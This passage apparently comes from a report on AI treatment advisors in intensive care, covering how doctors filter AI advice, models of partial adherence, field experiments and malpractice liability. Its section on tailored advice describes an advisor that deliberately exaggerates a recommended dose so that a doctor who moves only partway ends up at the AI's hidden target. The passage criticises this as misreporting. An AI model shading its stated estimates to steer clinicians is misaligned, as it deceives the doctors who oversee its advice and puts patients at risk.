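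Following the labels also made them look accurate. In the first experiment, the treatment rates imply that about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. This difference arose only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients had received the drug. A physician could have noticed this by comparing treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often. To find out whether the drug worked at all, the physician also needed untreated patients to compare with treated ones. But in the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a reliable comparison.

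The physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI had been tested, and Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on the AI could be reasonable in that position. We also cannot attribute all of the physicians' belief in the useless drug to the labels, because people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiments included no physicians who worked without labels.

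Intensive care provides much worse feedback than this. Outcomes are slow, and doctors don't see 60 patients in a row with identical chances of recovery. If doctors followed an advisor's unfamiliar recommendation for most patients, they would also have few other patients to compare them with. Bedside experience is therefore unlikely to reveal an advisor's subtle errors.

### Leaving the standard treatment

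In the radiotherapy study, the standard dose per session was 2 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) for lung cancer and 10 gray for liver cancer. Doctors sometimes chose other doses when they judged them better, especially to reduce side effects. But for liver cancer, they were more confident the closer their decision was to the standard, with a correlation of 0.32 before they saw the AI's advice and 0.48 afterwards. For lung cancer, the correlations were weak and not statistically significant.

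One doctor changed nothing in the lung cancer cases, pointing out that several trials had found no benefit from higher doses. In a liver cancer case, the same doctor lowered a planned dose from 7 gray to 4, close to the AI's 4.2, after seeing that the predicted control of the tumour hardly depended on the dose. The doctor judged each departure against evidence rather than habit, as a filter ought to. But Niraula and colleagues could not check whether the new doses were better for patients, and the predictions came from the same AI as the advice.

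A second doctor gave the AI's lung cancer advice the highest possible trust rating for every patient but also made no changes in response. A hospital that relied on questionnaires to learn whether its doctors used an advisor could be badly misled.

Clinicians can give more weight to what other doctors do than to what an AI recommends. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 intensive-care fellows, qualified doctors in specialist training, to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated sepsis patients. Each fellow worked on one patient without AI and on the other three with different displays. Some displays recommended a treatment or predicted the patient's risk, while others showed how often doctors had chosen each treatment for 100 similar patients.

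Fellows found it reassuring when most doctors had done what they were planning to do. In four instances, a fellow turned against a plan after learning that very few doctors had chosen it. One of these fellows wanted to stop fluids and give a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, until the display showed that "pretty much nobody did that". The display did not show how the few patients who had received that treatment fared. Information about common practice can therefore keep doctors close to it even if the AI is not constrained to stay close, and it can discourage a good departure as easily as a bad one.

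Fellows rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after finding their own explanation for it. Advice had more effect when it raised an option they had not considered. For one patient, 12 of the 19 fellows whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Of the six fellows who had no AI, one considered diuretics. Doctors might therefore consider an unusual treatment more fairly if an advisor listed it as an option before they settled on a plan. The same approach would also lead doctors to consider bad ideas, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the fellows' decisions improved.

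### Helping doctors tell the difference

Explanations are the most common proposal for helping doctors separate good advice from bad. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, listing the measurements that had most influenced the AI did not increase the influence of its advice on doctors. How useful doctors found these explanations was also unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Several complained that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. This is a particular problem for good departures, because an accurate explanation of a pattern that no doctor has noticed may look wrong to the doctors who read it.

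Designers could instead warn doctors that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 university students played clinicians, and such warnings reduced the bias they picked up from a faulty AI. But a general warning applies to every recommendation. If it works by lowering trust, the dermatologists' results suggest it would also make doctors less willing to take correct advice.

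A signal attached to each recommendation could be more useful, because doctors could use it to decide which advice to doubt. One display in the sepsis study did something like this by giving no estimate for any treatment that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received. This was sensible, but it frustrated fellows who wanted to know about uncommon treatments they thought promising. One said that the display had the potential to be the most useful but "never really provided an answer".

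Clinicians usually can't use a signal based on past records to tell whether a rarely tried treatment is a breakthrough or a mistake, because both get the same warning. They would need evidence from outside the records, such as a trial or a well-understood mechanism. The signal could help more with a choice between treatments that many doctors already use.

### How much restraint can review replace?

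Suppose a good departure helps a patient as much as a bad one harms a patient. If doctors followed all of an advisor's departures, more than half would have to be good for patients to benefit overall. If doctors followed 71% of the good ones and 17% of the bad ones, as they did with safe and unsafe doses on the simulated ward, only about 19% would have to be good. If they followed at least 84% of the good ones and at most 33% of the bad ones, as the ear clinicians did, the threshold would be no higher than 28%. If doctors couldn't tell good departures from bad ones at all, the threshold would be 50%, however many departures they blocked.

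Review helps less when mistakes do more harm. If a bad departure did ten times as much harm as a good one did good, 91% of departures would have to be good to break even without review, and about 71% with the filtering seen on the simulated ward. Both ward figures are optimistic for an advisor whose errors are subtle.

Review by a doctor and closeness constraints also catch some of the same errors. Doctors judge a dose largely by whether it looks reasonable, and they learn what looks reasonable from the same practice that supplies the reference policy. Both checks would usually catch an extreme overdose, but both could miss a less extreme error. Doctors may also stop an unfamiliar treatment that would have worked, so removing the constraint would not guarantee that patients received such treatments.

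Doctors' review is most useful when they know something the AI does not. A doctor who sees a patient struggling to breathe can refuse to give more fluid even if the records show no sign of trouble, whereas a constraint built from those records can't account for this. But a constraint isn't weakened by fatigue at the end of a night shift, and it limits how far a mistaken recommendation can shift the final dose. A designer who relies on review instead of this kind of constraint therefore still needs some protection against extreme doses, though it could be much narrower than a requirement to stay near average practice.

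The advice about the woman's treatment is of the kind that clinicians review least reliably. Most intensive-care doctors would not consider 100 ml of fluid or a modest dose of norepinephrine dangerous, so her doctor would probably see no reason to stop the treatment, even if it were wrong for her.

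## How advice should change when it is only partly followed

Designers usually choose an advisor's recommendations as if clinicians would carry out every one, but the studies in Kenya and Nigeria found that they often don't. This matters most when one step of a treatment depends on another, because following only part of a good plan can then be worse than following none of it.

### Mixing advice with usual practice

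Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model the policy that doctors actually carry out as

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

where π_alg is the advice, π_base is usual practice and θ is the adherence level, a number between 0 and 1. In each situation, the doctor follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise does what doctors usually do. The designers' task is to find the advice that makes this mixture as good as possible.

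Suppose usual practice is worth 0.6 to a patient. The advisor knows of a two-step plan that is worth 1 if the doctor completes it and 0 if the doctor takes only the first step, such as stopping one drug without starting its replacement. If the doctor follows each step with probability θ, there is a 1 − θ chance that the doctor never starts the plan, which leaves the patient with 0.6. The chance of completing both steps is θ², and otherwise the patient gets nothing. The average is

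θ² + 0.6(1 − θ)

which is better than 0.6 only if θ is above 0.6. At θ = 0.8 the advice yields 0.76. At θ = 0.5 it yields 0.55, so patients would do better if the advisor kept quiet.

Suppose the advisor could instead recommend a single change worth 0.7 that needs no second step. Recommending it yields 0.6 + 0.1θ.

| Adherence (θ) | Recommend the two-step plan | Recommend the single change |
|---|---|---|
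| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The plan is the best decision, but it is the best advice only when θ is above 0.7. The best advice changes only at that point. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in general, the best advice stays the same over a range of θ and then jumps. If θ is close enough to 1, designers can ignore partial adherence. If usual practice is the best advice at one level of adherence, it is also the best at every lower level. An advisor that adjusts to θ never does worse than usual practice, since it can always recommend usual practice.

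### The damage from a few refusals

An advisor that ignores partial adherence has no such guarantee. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ below 1, the mixture can be arbitrarily worse than usual practice. In their example, a plan is slightly better than usual practice if doctors complete it, but it takes the patient into a situation, such as a new treatment that doctors are not used to prescribing, where doctors' usual choice does lasting harm. With one choice of numbers for this example, usual practice is worth 98.0 and the completed plan 98.1, but the result is 88.8 if doctors follow the advice 95% of the time.

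Doctors' habits can also make up for flaws in the advice. In a variant of the example, the usual choice in the new situation is better than the advisor's. Usual practice is then worth 0.50 and always following the advice is worth 0.55, but following it half the time is worth 0.775. This can happen only if the advice was not the best possible.

Losses are smaller in a stylized medical example. A patient moves between five states of health, and the doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug. If the doctor always follows the advice, the best policy is a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three. The table shows what happens when an advisor recommends this policy to doctors who follow it only some of the time.

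| What doctors do when they don't follow the advice | Largest loss compared with the best advice | Adherence needed for the policy to be the best advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always give a low dose | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Always give a medium dose | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Always give a high dose | About 0% | 0.20 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why designers need to know both how often doctors refuse advice and what they do instead.

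### What a single number leaves out

Two hospitals with the same adherence can get opposite results. If half the doctors in one hospital follow every step of the advice and the other half follow none, the two-step plan yields an average of 0.8. If every doctor in the other hospital follows each step with probability 0.5, the plan yields 0.55. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula describes the second hospital, where each decision to follow the advice is independent. Intensive care may resemble this when a patient's doctor changes with the shift, because the next doctor may not continue what the previous one started.

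Doctors can also compromise between the advice and their own plan. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more general model that could cover this, in which the chance of each action can depend in any way on the advice and the situation. This model is more realistic but has many more numbers to estimate. Adherence can also change over time. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick and Carpenter, 2026) models patients who receive daily treatment recommendations. Whether a patient follows the next one depends on both the recommendations and the patient's past adherence.

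Even a single fixed θ is hard to measure, because a doctor's choice can match the advice without the doctor having followed it. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that designers who want the best worst-case result need to know only the lowest plausible θ. If the designers in the two-step example knew only that θ was between 0.5 and 0.8, they would recommend the single change. If θ turned out to be 0.8, the result would be 0.08 worse than under the best recommendation for that θ.

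The model's biggest simplification is the assumption that doctors refuse good and bad advice equally often. The doctors on the simulated ward stopped far more unsafe doses than safe ones. If real doctors also refuse mainly bad advice, the formula overstates the damage from their refusals.

### Why partial adherence is not a KL penalty

Partial adherence and a KL penalty both leave treatment somewhere between the advice and usual practice, but only the penalty rules out actions that doctors never take. Under partial adherence, if the advisor always recommends a dose that no doctor gives, a share θ of patients will still get it.

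In the earlier example with treatments A to D, the advisor greatly overestimates the reward of D, the rarest treatment, so without a constraint it would recommend D every time. Even if doctors followed that advice only one time in ten, the true average reward would fall from 0.17 to −0.04. With a KL penalty at β = 1, it would rise to 0.26 if doctors always followed the advice. Random refusals limit how many patients receive a bad treatment, but they don't limit how bad that treatment can be.

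Designers also control the penalty, but adherence depends on the people who use the advisor, and it may differ between hospitals or change after release. Designers therefore shouldn't treat expected refusals as a substitute for a constraint.

The two can be combined. For any one decision, the KL divergence of the treatment from usual practice is at most θ times that of the advice. But an advisor can stay close to usual practice at every step and still start a plan that doctors won't finish.

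### When to stay close and when to be bold

Low adherence is a reason to stay close to usual practice when the benefit of advice depends on later steps and stopping halfway does harm. It's a much weaker reason when each recommendation stands alone, because refusals then reduce the benefit of good advice but can't make it harmful. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if a decision has no effect on later ones, the best advice is the same at every level of adherence.

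That result assumes that doctors are as likely to follow bold advice as cautious advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet think it plausible that doctors follow a recommended dose more often when it is near the usual one, and they extend the model to allow for this. Suppose a small change would improve a patient's outcome by 0.1 and doctors would make it 60% of the time, for an average gain of 0.06. A large change that would improve the outcome by 0.3 is better advice as long as doctors would make it more than 20% of the time, so bold advice can be worth giving even if doctors usually reject it.

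The two parts of the advice for the woman with sepsis, cutting the fluid to 100 ml and starting norepinephrine, depend on each other. If her doctor only cuts the fluid, her blood pressure may stay dangerously low. Starting norepinephrine while still giving 500 ml of fluid would probably be less risky for the next hour. An advisor that expected the doctor to follow only part of the advice could recommend the norepinephrine first and suggest less fluid once her pressure had risen. It could still recommend departing from usual practice, but in an order that makes stopping partway reasonably safe.

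### Evidence from shops and warehouses

The best field evidence comes from business, where companies can vary their software's advice at random and measure the results. At a car-parts retailer, merchants overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced them on mature and declining products. One likely reason is that the tool had little sales history for newer products, so the merchants had better information. Changing the tool's advice to match the merchants' habits on every product would have preserved their mistakes on older products, while forcing them to follow the tool would have lost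 their better judgement on newer ones.

At Alibaba's warehouses in China, workers get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had a better solution because the algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress. At other times the instructions were too complicated to carry out exactly, or workers didn't want to follow them.

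Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those orders in advance. They tested this on 782,360 packages and 757 workers over two weeks in 2018, randomly assigning orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted orders, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower.

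The packing time is the more convincing result. Any advisor can raise adherence by recommending what people were going to do anyway, but that alone would not make them faster. The experiment also shows a drawback of imperfect predictions. Under the old algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted orders, so many of the changes were probably unnecessary. A slightly oversized box does little harm, but a hospital could do a great deal of harm if it withheld a better treatment from 70 patients because the doctors of another 30 would have refused it.

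### Small tips in a virtual kitchen

Another approach is to change one part of a person's practice at a time. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an online game in which players run a kitchen and try to finish four burger orders quickly. Their algorithm looks for the one tip that would most improve players' results if added to what they already do. In an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), the researchers explain that they considered allowing for partial adherence but chose tips as if players would follow them, because adoption is hard to predict before anyone has seen the tip.

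In the harder version of the game, the chef leaves after two rounds and players must manage with a sous-chef and a server. The algorithm's tip was that the server should cook twice. The fastest strategy requires this, though it seems wrong because the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes 8. Earlier players, asked to choose a tip for others, preferred that the server cook once. New players followed this tip more often than the algorithm's, but many players given no tip also had the server cook once, so some of those who followed it would have done so anyway. The algorithm's tip produced better results. In the last round, 19% of the players who had seen it found the fastest strategy, compared with less than 1% of the players in every other group.

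A third tip, that the sous-chef should plate twice, came from finding the most common differences between what players did and the best strategy. The tip was correct, but players who received it did worse than players with no tip. Bastani and colleagues think the players couldn't fit it into the rest of their play. This is the closest experimental parallel to the unfinished plan, because one correct step made the result worse when people didn't know the other steps.

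Getting more people to follow the advice didn't solve this. In a follow-up with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues paid some of them to follow the algorithm's tip. In the final round, adherence was 18% higher among the paid players than among those who had only seen the tip, but the paid players finished just 0.4 steps sooner in a game whose fastest strategy takes 34 steps. Introducing the tip gradually did not meaningfully raise adherence, which weakens the case for an advisor that leads doctors away from usual practice a little at a time.

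These players could replay the same kitchen several times, which doctors can't do with a case. The rate at which players followed the algorithm's tip more than doubled over four rounds as they saw that it worked.

More recent experiments vary how much advice people see. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes two online studies, with 316 and 964 participants, in which people chose exercise plans for fictitious patients. A system learned when to show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. It based this choice on the AI's confidence and on the person's skill and inclination to think carefully. Participants who used the version trained for accuracy made better decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. Withholding some advice can therefore help, at least when mistakes have no consequences for a real patient.

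### Does tailored advice hide the advisor's judgement?

Suppose an advisor estimates that the two-step plan is best but recommends usual practice because it expects the doctor not to finish the plan. The doctor may take this as agreement and become more confident in usual practice. A doctor who would have completed the plan never hears about it, and the patient gets 0.6 instead of 1. An estimate of θ that is too low can also go uncorrected, because doctors can't show that they would finish a plan the advisor never recommends.

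Exaggerated doses raise a more serious version of this objection. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, study an advisor whose audience moves only partway towards its recommendation. If a person starts at m and gives the advice a weight of w, the advisor can steer the person to a target r by recommending

m + (r − m)/w

Suppose the woman's doctor plans to give 500 ml of fluid and will move halfway towards the AI's figure. If the AI estimates that 300 ml is best, it should recommend 100 ml, which is the figure on the screen. The doctor can't tell whether 100 ml is the AI's real estimate or a figure set low to allow for the doctor moving only halfway. If the doctor trusts the AI completely, the woman gets 200 ml less than the AI's real estimate of what she needs.

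The method also depends on people not knowing about it. Liu and Sinchaisri assume the person takes the recommendation at face value. Once doctors learn an advisor exaggerates, they will discount its recommendations, and the designers will have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. In an experiment where 69 people made forecasts, Liu and Sinchaisri distorted one source's advice to cancel out the error in another's. This reduced the average error but didn't eliminate it. A forecasting game also involves much less risk than choosing a drug dose.

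One reply is that advice has always depended on what the listener will do. A doctor may prescribe a simpler treatment to a patient who is unlikely to complete a demanding one, and few people would call that dishonest. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) applies this idea to choosing hepatitis C treatments for people who also have HIV. Its rules use each patient's predicted adherence instead of assuming perfect adherence. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that designers too often focus on predicting outcomes and neglect how recommendations affect people's decisions. On this view, it is a mistake to recommend a plan that the doctor will probably abandon, even if it would work best when fully followed.

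This is a good reason to choose a more robust plan, but not to misreport a dose. An advisor may really believe "Give usual treatment, because the alternative is harmful unless you complete it", but if it says "Give 100 ml" when it estimates that 300 ml is best, it is misreporting its judgement.

Defenders of tailoring can point out that a closeness constraint also hides the advisor's judgement, since an advisor with a KL penalty often recommends something other than the treatment with the highest estimated reward. But designers use the penalty because they doubt those estimates, whereas when they exaggerate a dose, they trust the estimate and still show the doctor a different number.

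In most cases, the advisor could avoid the problem by showing the plan it estimates to be best, what happens if the doctor stops halfway, and a safer alternative for a doctor who can't commit to finishing. This might also make doctors more likely to take the second step, since a doctor who knows that half the plan is worth nothing has a strong reason to complete it or not to start. The extra text would take time to read and some doctors would ignore it, but the woman's doctor would at least know whether the AI's estimate was 100 ml or 300 ml.

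## How liability and regulation favour conventional advice

If the woman with sepsis dies, her family may sue, and a court will compare her doctor's decision with what other competent doctors would have done. That gives doctors a reason to prefer conventional advice and designers a reason to supply it. American rules on medical software also favour conventional advice, which qualifies more easily for an exemption from device regulation.

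### The standard of care

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice must generally prove that the doctor had a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A breach means falling below the standard of care. American courts traditionally defined that standard by custom. A doctor had to show the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally possess (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Some courts now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, which leaves more room to argue that a common practice was careless or an uncommon one sound. Under either test, jurors usually decide after hearing experts hired by each side, though most cases settle before they reach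 a jury.

Both tests make an unusual treatment harder to defend than a customary one, and "the AI recommended it" is not much of a defence.

However, the standard of care usually covers a range of treatments. The woman's doctor could defend the AI's 100 ml of fluid by citing the European guideline, which treats 30 ml per kilogram as an upper limit, and ARISE FLUIDS, in which early vasopressors did about as well as more fluid. Advice that has no support outside the records the AI learned from carries a much greater legal risk.

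It would also be hard to prove that either treatment caused her death. Courts usually ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a better dose would have cut the risk of death from 33% to 28% and harmed nobody. It would have saved only five of every 33 patients who died, so any one of them would probably have died anyway.

### Eight combinations of advice and response

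In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) considered how the law would treat a doctor who uses a medical AI. The AI's advice can be standard or nonstandard, and correct or incorrect, and the doctor can follow or reject it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that a doctor is liable only when departing from the standard of care injures the patient. The table applies that rule, assuming that a doctor who rejects standard treatment gives nonstandard treatment, and vice versa.

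| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, correct | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Standard, correct | Rejects | Injured | Yes |
| Standard, incorrect | Follows | Injured | No |
| Standard, incorrect | Rejects | Unharmed | No |
| Nonstandard, correct | Follows | Unharmed | No |
| Nonstandard, correct | Rejects | Injured | No |
| Nonstandard, incorrect | Follows | Injured | Yes |
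| Nonstandard, incorrect | Rejects | Unharmed | No |

The patient is injured in four of the eight cases, but the doctor is liable in only two. In the other two, the injury came from standard treatment. A doctor who always gives standard care is never liable, so following unusual advice, however good, brings no legal advantage. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI is as a "confirmatory tool", but objected that this would waste much of its value. They also expected the law to change if AI became part of the standard of care, according to MedTech Dive.

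Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, also warns doctors about following AI advice that diverges from the standard of care. But in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), he reports almost no AI-related lawsuits so far. With so few cases, the best evidence on how juries would decide comes from experiments.

### How potential jurors judge treatment decisions

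In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited a representative sample of American adults to respond to a scenario adapted from Price and colleagues. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer, whose hospital routinely uses an approved AI system. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. Her doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and she is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, so a higher score suggests a lower risk of liability. The researchers excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks, which left 1,356 in the analysis.

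Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults.

| Doctor's decision | Liable under the rule above? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Rejected standard advice | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
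| Rejected nonstandard advice | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In 2020, participants scored a doctor who rejected the AI's nonstandard dose 1.2 points lower than one who accepted its standard dose, although both gave the same treatment. Participants who cared only about custom would have scored the two equally. The doctor who rejected the nonstandard dose also scored half a point below the one who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice. Refusing unusual advice therefore gave the doctor less protection than Price and colleagues' rule implies.

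The newer American results follow the same order, and Tacconelli and colleagues consider them a successful replication, but the differences are much smaller. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, and the gap between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice fell from 0.54 to a statistically insignificant 0.13. Jurors may have become less impressed by AI, although the two studies also worded the question differently.

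In Germany, judges usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, so doctors' opinions matter more than the public's. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore also surveyed 248 German hospital doctors. On average, the doctors rated the reasonableness of accepting standard advice at 6.03 and of rejecting it at 5.31. They considered accepting nonstandard advice about as reasonable as accepting standard advice, and gave rejecting nonstandard advice an average of 5.79. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate preference for accepting nonstandard advice.

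These ratings are not verdicts, and participants heard no expert testimony. In the story, the AI was always wrong when the doctor accepted its advice and always right when the doctor rejected it. Some of the penalty for rejecting advice may therefore reflect hindsight, which would be weaker in a real trial if nobody could tell whether the AI had been right.

### When the AI finds what a doctor missed

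Hindsight is especially powerful in diagnosis. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two fictional lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and others that an AI had found it.

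In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the AI had found the bleed, 72.9% did. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). A radiologist who misses something may therefore face more legal risk if an AI caught it than if no AI had been used.

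Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Information about errors also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. This leniency is reasonable because the disagreements that lead to lawsuits are unrepresentative. If nine in ten of an AI's warnings are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right, but juries will hear only about cases in which the warning was real.

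Reviewing a scan twice may also reduce a radiologist's liability. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which Bernstein's team used the brain-bleed case again. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice, although the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion either way.

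These percentages don't carry over to treatment. When a radiologist misses a brain bleed that the AI detected, the patient's decline makes the mistake obvious. But if the woman's doctor gives 500 ml of fluid and she dies, nobody can show that the AI's plan would have saved her. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI can also order another scan, which may be wasteful but covers both possibilities, while the woman's doctor has to choose a dose.

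### Exposed either way

Unusual advice can create a legal risk for the doctor whether or not the doctor follows it. If the doctor follows it and the patient does badly, experts may testify that no competent colleague would have done the same. If the doctor rejects it and the patient does badly, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the recommendation. Advice that matches what the doctor already planned creates neither problem, so a hospital worried about lawsuits has a reason to buy an advisor that stays close to usual practice.

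But such an advisor can also add to the pressure on a doctor to follow custom, even when the doctor has information the AI lacks. Suppose the AI recommends the usual 500 ml, but the doctor gives the woman less because she is struggling to breathe. If she dies, the doctor will have departed from both custom and the AI's advice, the combination that scored lowest in all three public samples.

As a precaution, clinicians can record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites this recommendation from an opinion article by Sokol, who also reports the first negligence claims against England's National Health Service that name AI as a possible factor. If a clinician rejected the advice, a note that the patient was struggling to breathe would be a much better defence than no explanation.

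### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A law passed in 2016 exempts certain software that advises health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
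- It uses medical information of the kind clinicians already rely on, which according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* includes guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) gives the purpose of this criterion, which is that professionals should not "rely primarily" on the software.

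The requirement for independent review favours conventional advice. A program that recommends 2.4 litres of fluid for the woman can show her doctor the guideline and her weight, and the doctor can check the calculation in seconds. A system that recommends only 100 ml, based on patterns in thousands of records, has no guideline to show. It could list the measurements that most influenced its recommendation, but her doctor could not use them to check the dose.

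The guidance does not forbid unusual advice, because software outside the exemption can still reach hospitals as a regulated device. A system that proposes untested doses arguably should face that scrutiny. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the 2026 version more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation. But software for time-critical decisions is still more likely to count as a device, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Setting hourly doses for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure could well be such a decision, so even a guideline-based advisor might not qualify for the exemption.

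Advice that is easy to check can still be wrong. For example, a program that recommended compression stockings after a stroke could once have cited national guidelines in support.

Whether a doctor can check an AI's advice also matters in English negligence law. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment, even if most doctors would have chosen another. *Bolitho* adds that the supporting opinion must withstand logical scrutiny. Together, these tests can protect a doctor who follows a well-reasoned minority practice, but not one who gives a dose that only an AI recommends. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that doctors should not have a legal duty to use an AI just because it performs better than they do on average. For such a duty to arise, the system would also need regulatory approval,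 the backing of medical institutions and enough transparency for doctors to make a defensible decision. On that view, a doctor who refused an AI's advice would not be liable merely because the advice turned out to be right.

### The doctors' proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants to move some of the liability away from doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an October framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. In November, the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA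 would hold that organization or the vendor responsible for harmful errors.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives some of the reasons doctors want this protection. An AI may use incomplete laboratory results to make a plausible recommendation that the doctor cannot verify. Developers can also use contracts to avoid responsibility. In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

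The proposal would protect a doctor who follows bad advice, but a doctor who refuses good advice could still face a jury that has seen the AI's recommendation. Doctors would then be safest following whatever the AI recommended, and patients would lose the protection of doctors who stop dangerous doses. Developers would also have a new reason to keep their advice conventional, because they would pay for its failures. However, the performance data the AMA wants companies to disclose might help doctors who refuse the AI's advice, as error rates did in Bernstein's experiment.

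### Custom or patient safety?

Suppose an AI's unusual advice is right 80% of the time, and wrongly following it does as much harm as wrongly refusing it. Under Price and colleagues' rule, following the advice could make the doctor liable in 20% of cases, while refusing it never could. A doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would always refuse, and 80% of patients would get the worse treatment. The doctor would still refuse if the AI were right 99% of the time.

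If jurors instead blamed doctors equally for following bad advice and refusing good advice, refusing would carry four times the legal risk. The doctor's interest would then match the patients'. The American participants in 2023 came close to judging this way, at least for one hypothetical cancer case. Real juries can do so only if they learn whether the advice was right, which is often impossible to know for a dose of fluid.

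Custom has some merit as a legal standard, since one patient's outcome usually doesn't show courts or doctors which treatment was better. The standard discourages doctors from acting on estimates as weak as the AI Clinician's. But it protects patients only where established practice is sound, and trials have overturned many established practices. It also makes improvements harder to adopt, because a new treatment becomes customary only after enough doctors have accepted the legal risk of using it. Randomized trials can reduce that risk by giving doctors evidence to cite before a treatment is common. After ARISE FLUIDS, the woman's doctor would have a much stronger defence for starting norepinephrine early than with the AI's recommendation alone.

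## Narrower constraints that leave room for improvement

A KL penalty discourages all unusual recommendations, whether they are dangerous, untested or just out of fashion. Designers who know which departures from expert practice worry them can restrict only those.

### Forbidding specific dangers

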